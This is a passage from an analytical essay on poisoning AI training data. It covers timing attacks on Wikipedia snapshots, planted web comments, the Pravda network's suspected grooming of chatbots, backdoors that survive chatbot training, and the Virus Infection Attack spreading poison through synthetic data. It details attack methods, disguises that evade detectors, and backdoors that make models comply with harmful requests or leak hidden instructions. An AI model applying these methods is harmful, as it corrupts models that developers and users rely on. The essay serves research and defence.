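Their other attack exploits timing. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes regular snapshots for them instead. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the program that made the snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before the program copied it. Even if volunteers reverted the edit minutes later, it would stay in the snapshot permanently.

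Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They concede that Wikipedia would block anyone editing on that scale, but an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents needs only a tiny fraction of its millions of articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

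### Fixes and what came of them

For lists of pictures, the proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash. The dataset's maker publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the original picture was clean, but it also discards many harmless pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Requiring matching hashes would therefore discard about 62% of the available pictures. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers know how to defeat such fingerprints.

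For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimate this would protect 89.5% of articles from an attacker who doesn't keep repeating a malicious edit. A stronger option is to delay each snapshot by a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as many malicious edits in the snapshot.

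By 2024, when the paper appeared at a security conference, the makers of six datasets had published hashes, including LAION-400M and CC-3M. Carlini and colleagues had also added a hash check to the program behind about three-quarters of the download requests they logged. But the check is optional, and three large datasets were released without hashes after the researchers' first warning. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

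The conference's reviewers objected that the attack only works where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks, and that adoption has been slow because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

### Comments under other people's articles

Hashes offer much less protection for text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because a page may have contained poison from the start. An attacker doesn't need to own the page, since many websites let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training dataset. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with poisoned ones, without posting any online, then ran the pages through the filters used to build the public dataset Dolma 3.

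About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get poison into 250 training documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Some of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post much fewer than 190,000 comments. But moderators might delete the comments, and a simulation on stored pages can't measure how often that would happen.

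I'm more doubtful that 250 planted comments would be enough. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the Anthropic study averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish. So 250 comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words of poison, compared with 420,000 tokens in 250 of the study's documents. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough, and the answer depends on whether a model is affected by the number of poisoned documents or by their total length.

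Filtering accounted for most of the comments that were excluded. Simple rules based on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. These filters evaluate whole pages, so a poisoned comment is more likely to pass if the article above it is good. They aren't designed to detect poison, which is hard to find when a few hundred poisoned documents are hidden among hundreds of millions of clean ones.

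Removing duplicates made no difference because the filter in this test compared whole documents, and two articles with the same comment still count as different documents. A filter that compared individual passages might catch repeated comments, but an attacker could vary the wording.

Having a model rewrite web pages before training on them, as some developers do, offered more protection against some kinds of poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the Anthropic study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Poison that reads like an ordinary opinion is therefore harder to remove this way than poison that looks strange.

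### Who trains on the poison

The 250-document attack is well targeted in terms of inputs, since the models wrote normally without the trigger. In the German experiment, the poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard tests differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point. Phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this spillover mostly disappeared with more training on clean data.

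The attacker has far less control over which models train on the poison. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other public datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. A poisoned page in Common Crawl can therefore reach anyone who trains on any of the three. If the same number of documents works at every model size, poison meant for one company's largest model can also affect a university's small one.

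A secret trigger reduces the harm to bystanders. An attacker who types the trigger only into one company's chatbot will disrupt only that chatbot, even if a dozen others contain the backdoor. Bystanders lose this protection if the attacker puts the trigger where many models will read it. Anthropic gives the example of placing it on particular websites, where it would disrupt every model that has the backdoor and retrieves those pages.

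Differences between developers' filters also limit the spread. Suppose exactly 250 planted documents reach one developer's training data, and another developer's filters let through only 40% as many. The second developer gets 100, and attacks with 100 documents failed at every model size in the Anthropic study. But an attacker who can't see the filters will probably plant more documents than necessary, so enough may reach the second developer for the attack to work there too.

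People can also escape the poison because of when they downloaded the data. A lab that downloaded LAION-400M before an attacker bought the lapsed domains has the original pictures, and the poison affects only later downloads. Similarly, a bad edit in Wikipedia's 1 June snapshot may be missing from the 20 June one. This gives the attacker little control over who is affected. Poison can also spread to datasets derived from the first one. Carlini and colleagues found that people seldom download the largest lists whole and mostly use them as sources for smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics.

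A web server can send different pictures to different visitors, so an attacker who owns a domain could in principle recognise one company's download program and poison only that company's copy. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, and they identified downloads by internet address, which often doesn't reveal who is downloading.

An attacker can target a single developer most directly by poisoning data that only that developer collects, such as answers written by its contractors, archives it has licensed exclusively and conversations with its own users. This poison does not affect competitors unless the developer shares the data or the model. The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that fewer than a hundred examples could be enough, so the attacker mainly needs access to the data. Souly and colleagues say an attacker might be able to infiltrate the contractors who supply it, but note that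 researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of attacks through the public web.

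## The Pravda network and the chatbots it reached

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models through the public web is the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The sites take all their material from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and translate it by machine.

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first described the network in February 2024 as Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner once worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). This links the network to the state indirectly, through Crimea rather than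 Moscow.

The fullest count of the sites is in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The nonprofit found 97 distinct sites on 182 domains and subdomains. Most target a country, but some target a language, an organisation such as NATO, or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron.

The same report is the source of the widely repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year, which is a rough estimate. The researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network. One Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same method would give about 2 million a year. But the sample didn't include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48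 hours. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gives 3.6 million as the output for 2024, a year the sample didn't cover. Many of the articles are copies of one another.

### What is known about its purpose

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the sites were meant for machines because they are hard for people to use, with no search function and unreliable scrolling. NewsGuard cites estimates of about 1,000 visitors a month for each of two sites, and the network's Telegram channels average 43 followers. Yet the operators use search engine optimisation to rank higher in search results, and they publish lists of their pages that crawlers can follow.

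The project called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a narrative so that large language models (LLMs) become more likely to repeat it. The term applies whether the narrative reaches the models through data poisoning or live web search.

The project favoured grooming as the explanation but listed two other motives that could also apply. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that more people see their claims, or to make the claims more believable by repeating them in many places. Search engine optimisation would serve all three purposes. The project also said the network began in February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. This timing is weak evidence of grooming, because NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022 and a footnote in the project's own report puts it in early 2022.

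NewsGuard went further and claimed to have confirmed the intent. Its most direct evidence is a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the Pravda sites. Leaked documents, reported by Bloomberg and summarised in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, contain more explicit plans. They describe reference websites built for AI developers to scrape, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. But those plans belong to the Social Design Agency, a different Russian operator. Some Russian propagandists clearly want to influence AI. It is reasonable to infer that Pravda's own operators do too, but this has not been confirmed.

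### A third of answers, or a twentieth

The Pravda network became famous when NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
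| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two studies found Pravda links at fairly similar rates. They differ much more on how often the chatbots repeated a claim, probably in good part because they used different prompts.

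NewsGuard tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that obeyed every malign prompt but handled all the others correctly would have an overall misinformation rate of 33%. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot misleads people who ask innocent questions.

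One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social media app, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons why he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no links to Pravda for that question. Asking whether the ban happened encourages a chatbot to check the claim instead of supplying a reason for it.

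Wording can't be the whole explanation, because NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots said yes. The studies also tested different claims, and three of the 13 prompts in the later study were about widely debunked ones, which are easy to get right. NewsGuard's scoring was also stricter. It counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

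The later chatbots may also have had better sources available, since NewsGuard's own corrections had been online for weeks by late April. An author at UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally tried the Truth Social and Azov prompts that November. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both stories and linked to fact-checkers.

The 5% figure is no better as an estimate of everyday risk, because it depends just as much on the choice of prompts. It also combines results from chatbots that performed very differently. Google's Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 cases, but almost all the links to Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot.

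### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. All 34 answers with Pravda links answered narrow questions. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

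Chatbots did much worse in an October 2026 test in which every question fell into such a gap. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Most of those answers attributed the claim to someone or added a warning, but Claude presented it as true in 28% of them and Mistral in 48%. That is roughly 20% and 34% of all answers, well above the 5% in the Misinformation Review.

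Grooming and data voids would both make Pravda links appear mainly in answers about obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues treat the two as alternatives, and argue that if grooming worked, the links would turn up in answers to all kinds of prompts. But in the experiments on image generators, poison worked best on concepts with little clean data, and a propagandist's text should likewise have most influence on topics nobody else has written about.

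Their better argument is that an operator who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, but the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly.

### Search results or training data

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda claim may have retrieved it from the web when asked, rather than learned it in training. In NewsGuard's test, one chatbot cited a Pravda article in support of the Azov story. The article was dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report. As with the hot dog hoax, it was too new to have been in the training data, so the chatbot must have found it through search. Similarly, when the Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral answered yes and cited Russia's defence ministry, which had made the claim only that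 summer.

The simplest way to tell the two routes apart is to ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. A false claim that persists without search may come from the weights. The test would also need invented claims that nobody has published, because a model may accept a false premise it has never seen. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues made this comparison. Both tested chatbots as ordinary users find them, and many of those chatbots search the web.

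The Global Disinformation Index tried something similar by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search. In 34 matched pairs of answers, those sites appeared in the search results 30 times without the block and once with it. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to establish much, and Claude could still have read the same claims on sites that weren't blocked.

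DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines training data most closely. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, searched the Common Crawl archive, which held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Pravda's articles far outnumber the 250 documents in the Anthropic experiments. But those documents planted a rare trigger, while Pravda's articles compete with everything else written about Ukraine.

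DFRLab tested whether propaganda had got past a developer's filters by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether the model could continue it. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

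DFRLab couldn't run a meaningful test on Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore much better supported for RT than for Pravda. Testing for memorised articles is also an imperfect way to detect influence, because a model may recite an article but reject its claims when a user asks about them, or learn a claim without memorising any one article.

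A conclusive experiment would train two models on data that differed only in whether it included Pravda's articles. Nobody appears to have published one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* made this kind of comparison with artificial propaganda, which biased small models even when it didn't imitate a chat. But this is little evidence of how strongly Pravda's articles have influenced a commercial chatbot. The model without Pravda's articles may already exist, since the developers of the model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the network's domains from its training data.

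### Russian-language answers in Latvia and Sweden

The largest study so far suggests that the Pravda network matters less than its fame implies. Researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026, *LLM grooming, measured*). Answers in Russian cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources, about 1%, led to the Pravda network. The assistants much more often cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the news agency Sputnik.

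The finished study suggests that the models were not deliberately poisoned. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, and in Sweden 20.9% of Russian-language answers also cited such sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. Two months before publication, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had said that someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately, partly because a test in a second country had found nothing similar.

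Answers cited such a source most often on history, language and national minorities (54.3%) and on the positions of political parties (52.9%). The wording of the question again affected the rate, which was 80% for a question about discrimination against Russian speakers and 56.7% for a neutral one about minority-language rights.

These topics are well documented, which seems to contradict the data-void explanation. Both findings could hold if a topic is well covered in Latvian but state-linked sites dominate Russian-language search results. The studies also measure different things. The answers in Latvia were mostly factual, and citing the Russian foreign ministry on its own position is different from repeating an invented story.

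Studies disagree on whether the language of the prompt matters. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. According to Riddle's summary, 18% of the answers contained pro-Kremlin narratives or links, and the language of the prompt made little difference. The topic mattered much more, and questions about NATO and peace talks led to such sources far more often than questions about refugees. The choice of languages may explain the disagreement, because Russian stood out in Latvia and Sweden.

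### One body of text, many companies' products

The network's operators can't choose which chatbots pick up their articles. Of the eight chatbots in NewsGuard's test that showed their sources, seven cited Pravda. How much each product relies on Russian sources depends on its maker. In the Latvian study, Gemini cited sources linked to hostile states in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, while OpenAI's search assistant did so in 16.8%, although both could draw on the same web.

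The effect is limited to a narrower range of questions, but this isn't good evidence that the operators targeted them. Pravda's articles cover the whole news agenda, and they appear in chatbot answers mainly on topics that other outlets haven't covered. An operator could exploit this by inventing stories too obscure for anyone to debunk, but they would reach only the few people who ask about them.

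Removing the network from search results would not remove its claims, because it copies them from elsewhere. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had 2,183 search results in nine languages checked for Russian propaganda by trained coders. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported the propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents that Wikipedia editors have also cited Pravda pages as sources. These citations give the claims another way into search results and training data.

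If the articles do affect model weights, small developers are again the most exposed, this time because they depend more on public archives. Chance also plays a large part in which articles those archives capture. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run.

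## From a poisoned model to the models built on it

Small developers rarely train a model from scratch. They usually adapt an existing model or train on text written by a larger one, and either can carry poison. A backdoor in the existing model's weights has to survive the developer's retraining. For poison to spread through generated text, the larger model first has to include it in what it writes.

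### US road signs and a Swedish classifier

*BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks, used traffic signs to test whether a new model can inherit a backdoor through the weights it is built on. The researchers trained networks to sort photos of US signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. One trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. In one version of the attack, the network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. In another version, the square was meant to produce a random wrong answer, and the network recognized 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

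The researchers then simulated a victim who downloads the poisoned network to build a classifier for Swedish signs. Because the Swedish signs had five classes instead of three, the victim replaced the last three layers, which choose the class, and trained the new ones from scratch on clean Swedish photos. The victim kept the early layers, which detect features, unchanged. Reusing layers this way was a common way to save time and data.

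| Swedish classifier built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The poisoned US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the clean classifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the poisoned one's by 13.3. A victim who compared the two on clean photos would have preferred the poisoned one. But the inherited backdoor was far weaker than the original. The poisoned Swedish classifier still recognised most signs that carried the trigger, whereas the US network had recognised almost none. An attacker would also find it hard to choose in advance which wrong class the trigger produces, because the victim discards the layers that linked the trigger to a particular class.

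The backdoor survived retraining because the victim kept the early layers, which detected the trigger, and replaced only the later layers that used this signal. In the last of the early layers, the researchers found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish classifier.

The researchers strengthened the inherited backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and with a factor of 100, to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%, which might discourage a careful user from adopting the model. This step changes the weights directly, so it is available to someone who publishes a model but not to someone who can only poison its training data.

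A person who publishes a poisoned model has little control over who uses it. *BadNets* examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of ready-trained networks, and found that scripts could convert its models for at least six other software packages. Twenty-two entries had no published hash, so users could not check what they had downloaded. One popular model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected a harmless update, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

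Lu, Yang and colleagues showed in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* that poisoning a developer's own data can damage a model even when the pre-trained weights it is built on are clean. The damage was small when the poisoned pictures had to look normal.

### Which backdoors survive chatbot training

The Swedish retraining left the model's early layers unchanged. But turning a language model into a chatbot, by fine-tuning it and then training it on people's ratings, can change weights throughout the model, which leaves fewer unchanged weights where a backdoor could survive.

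Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four behaviours in separate models by poisoning their pre-training data, then gave each model ordinary chatbot training on clean data to see whether the behaviours persisted. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights and were pre-trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after chatbot training |
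|---|---|---|
| Writes gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeats the private instructions in its prompt | Yes | Models with more than a billion weights leaked more text than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favours one product, or a false fact, in a comparison | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

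Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that three of four attacks persist, but they count any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence. The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. For the comparison attack, they checked which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, such as whether HP or Epson makes better printers. A shift in that measure is a weaker result, though it would affect everyone who asks about printers, because this attack has no trigger.

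The attacker in these experiments didn't need to know how the developer would train the chatbot. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the formats of five other models, and the developer's format differed from all of them.

The amount of poison doesn't explain why one behaviour disappeared. The backdoor for harmful requests left no consistent rise in unsafe answers, even with about 100 million poisoned tokens. The gibberish backdoor survived with only about a million, or 0.001% of the tokens, which is roughly the scale of the 250-document attack (420,000 tokens).

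A more likely explanation is that chatbot training covers harmful requests anyway. The safety examples came from the same public collection as the harmful questions in the poison, so the developer trained the model to do the opposite on very similar questions. Nothing in the developer's training data showed the model what to write after a nonsense trigger. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the answers often became incoherent, so the trigger still had an effect. A more capable model might have written the harmful answer.

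A small experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* fits the first explanation. Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that switches a model from English to German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, roughly as safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

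Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against, an advantage that a real developer lacks. A developer unaware of the backdoor will train against it only by luck, unless safety training targets that behaviour in every model. Backdoors that make a chatbot explain how to commit crimes should therefore be among the easiest to remove by accident, while those that make it insert a product into its recommendations should be among the hardest.

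Training on unrelated clean data can also weaken a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fell close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. Nightshade's poison also survived a large update with clean pictures, so ordinary further training seems to be an unreliable way to remove poison.

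How quickly a backdoor fades is also hard to predict from its initial success rate. Souly and colleagues mixed the poison for the German backdoor into the training data in three ways. All three versions succeeded nearly 100% of the time at first, then faded at different speeds during further training on clean text. One version's success rate initially fell faster than another's but was higher 3,000 steps later. With only three cases, the team declined to say what causes the differences.

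The timing of poison in training also matters. Poison near the end is followed by less clean data that could undo it, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 or more examples worked well there. But many developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, so that each step changes the weights less, and late poison mostly failed under such a schedule. Someone who plants pages on the web can't control when a model trains on them. Their pages would be spread roughly evenly through the data, which worked best in these experiments.

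The evidence on model size is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some backdoors survived safety training, and did so more often in larger models. However, they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, not by adding a few hundred web pages to the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size except for leaked prompts, where larger models did worse, but they trained their models on only about 5% of the full dataset's text. These experiments show that a backdoor can outlast some later training, but they don't show how often it would do so in a commercial model with hundreds of billions of weights.

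### Why model-written data is usually clean

A developer who trains a model on another model's answers never receives that model's weights, so the weights can't carry a backdoor over. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether the text of the answers can spread the poison instead. In their set-up, one developer has unknowingly trained a poisoned model. A second developer collects a large set of questions, has the poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the questions and answers. The attacker has no influence over the questions.

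The upstream model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 2% (80 or 100) were poisoned. Some of the poison had no trigger and was meant to plant an opinion of Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. The rest planted backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, write negative comments or refuse to answer.

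Most of these attacks worked well on the upstream model, with success rates often above 80%, but hardly any of the poison appeared in the synthetic data. Infection rates for backdoors ranged from zero to 0.45%. For poison without a trigger, the highest rate was 1.10% and the others were 0.22% or lower. The paper's text gives ordinary infection rates as below 0.1%. Several values in its tables are higher, but they still show that little of the poison reached the synthetic data.

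Liang and colleagues explain this with the questions. They examined about 4.3 million of them from three public datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, and looked for questions that touched on the poison's subject. The shares were 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%, depending on the subject and the dataset. In the dataset with about 939,000 questions, 0.24% is some 2,250 questions. The infection rate should then be roughly:

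infection rate ≈ share of questions on the poison's subject × success rate on those questions

Even an attack that always succeeded would infect only about 0.24% of the answers if its subject came up in 0.24% of the questions. Adding more poison upstream can't make the subject come up more often, and Liang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who poisoned 40% of the upstream data would do no better.

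The limit isn't strict, because an answer can bring up a subject that the question doesn't mention. A model can use *e* to solve a problem that doesn't ask about it, which may be why the false value of *e* had the highest ordinary infection rate. Less of an attack reaches the next model when the attack is narrower. The limit is stricter for secret triggers, for example, because a developer's questions almost never contain them.

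### Poison inside ordinary answers

To get around this, Liang and colleagues designed the Virus Infection Attack. It places the poison inside ordinary answers to unrelated questions, so the model learns to include it in everyday output. The second developer then collects the poison without asking about its subject.

Most versions of the attack had infection rates between about 20% and 88%. A few failed, with rates as low as 0.16%. The table shows results for two kinds of backdoor. BadNet, named after the traffic-sign attack, uses a single trigger, and CTBA uses a trigger in several parts.

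| Backdoor | Planted behaviour | Success on the upstream model: ordinary poison | Success: new method | Infection rate: ordinary poison | Infection rate: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Complies with harmful requests | 85.86% | 89.90% | 0.05% | 64.53% |
| BadNet | Writes negative comments | 99.50% | 56.57% | 0.15% | 52.97% |
| BadNet | Refuses to answer | 100% | 58.29% | 0.02% | 56.92% |
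| CTBA | Refuses to answer | 99.50% | 27.50% | 0.40% | 64.15% |

The new method often made the backdoor less reliable in the upstream model. Combining it with ordinary poison mostly restored the success rate. For the BadNet backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer, the success rate reached 100%, with an infection rate of 78.72%. But Liang and colleagues caution that this combination doesn't guarantee a high success rate in the downstream model, which learns only from what appears in the upstream model's answers.

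The attack spreads because it is not narrowly targeted. The poison appears in answers that have nothing to do with its subject, so a user who asks the infected model for a travel plan may read that OpenAI is the best technology company. By the usual measure of collateral damage, this is very poor targeting. It also makes the attack conspicuous, since a developer who reads a few dozen of their model's answers before releasing it would probably notice the same odd claim in half of them. Software that counts repeated sentences should find it even faster.

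Liang and colleagues tested how hard the poison is to find in the upstream training data, rather than in the model's answers. Their detector flags sudden jumps in perplexity, which tend to occur where someone has inserted a sentence that doesn't belong. It caught 87.2% of poisoned examples from a crude version of the attack, 45.6% when the attacker chose the insertion more carefully, and 29.2% with the best disguise. In all three cases it also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

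The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which understates the problem of wrong flags when poison is rare. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 2% poison, the detector would catch about 29 of the 100 poisoned examples and flag about 666 clean ones. A longer measuring window reduced the wrong flags to 4.8%, but it also reduced recall for the disguised versions to between 10% and 12%.

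Disguise could also make the attack less effective. In one comparison, it lowered the detector's recall from 49.2% to 33.2%, but it cut the infection rate from 57.9% to 23.0% for the opinion about Trump and from 57.5% to 14.5% for the false value of *e*. The claim about OpenAI spread almost as well as before, at 58.0%, so the reduction depends on what the attacker wants to spread.

### A reproduction ratio for poison

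Epidemiologists describe a disease by how many people each infected person infects. If the number is above one, the disease spreads, and if it stays below one, the disease dies out. A similar ratio for poison compares the share of poisoned examples before and after one generation:

reproduction ratio = infection rate of the synthetic data ÷ poisoned share of the original data

Liang and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, so the values here are calculated from their results. The original share was always 2%. For an ordinary BadNet backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025, so each generation would have a fortieth of the previous one's poison. The highest infection rate for any ordinary attack, 1.10%, gives a ratio of 0.55, so all the ordinary attacks fall below one. With the new method, the BadNet backdoor has a ratio of 64.53 ÷ 2, or about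 32, and even the disguised false value of *e* has a ratio of about 7.

The poisoned share can't keep growing 32-fold each generation, because poison that starts in 2% of the examples is in about 65% after one generation and can't exceed 100% after two. The ratio describes how easily the poison starts to spread, and its later spread depends on several other factors.

Mixing is the simplest. Few developers train only on answers from a single model. If the infected answers make up a share s of the new training data, the ratio becomes:

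ratio after mixing = s × infection rate ÷ original poisoned share

To keep the poison's share from falling, s, the share of data taken from the infected model, must be at least 2 ÷ 64.53, or about 3.1%. If a developer took a tenth of its data from the infected model, 6.5% of the data would be poisoned, more than three times the original 2%. With the ordinary BadNet backdoor, the poison's share would fall even if the infected model generated all the data.

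Filters reduce the ratio further, but they would have to be very good. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisoned answers and keeps every clean one. Of 10,000 answers, about 645 poisoned and 3,547 clean ones remain, so about 15% of the remaining data is still poisoned. To bring that share below the original 2%, the filter would have to catch about 99% of the poisoned answers. This may be quite possible when a phrase recurs in most of the answers.

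The ratio also doesn't account for attacks that need only a fixed number of poisoned examples. At an infection rate of 0.05%, a million synthetic answers contain 500 poisoned ones, more than the 50 to 90 that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those answers would plant the backdoor again only if they paired the trigger with the behaviour, which is unlikely when the questions don't contain the trigger.

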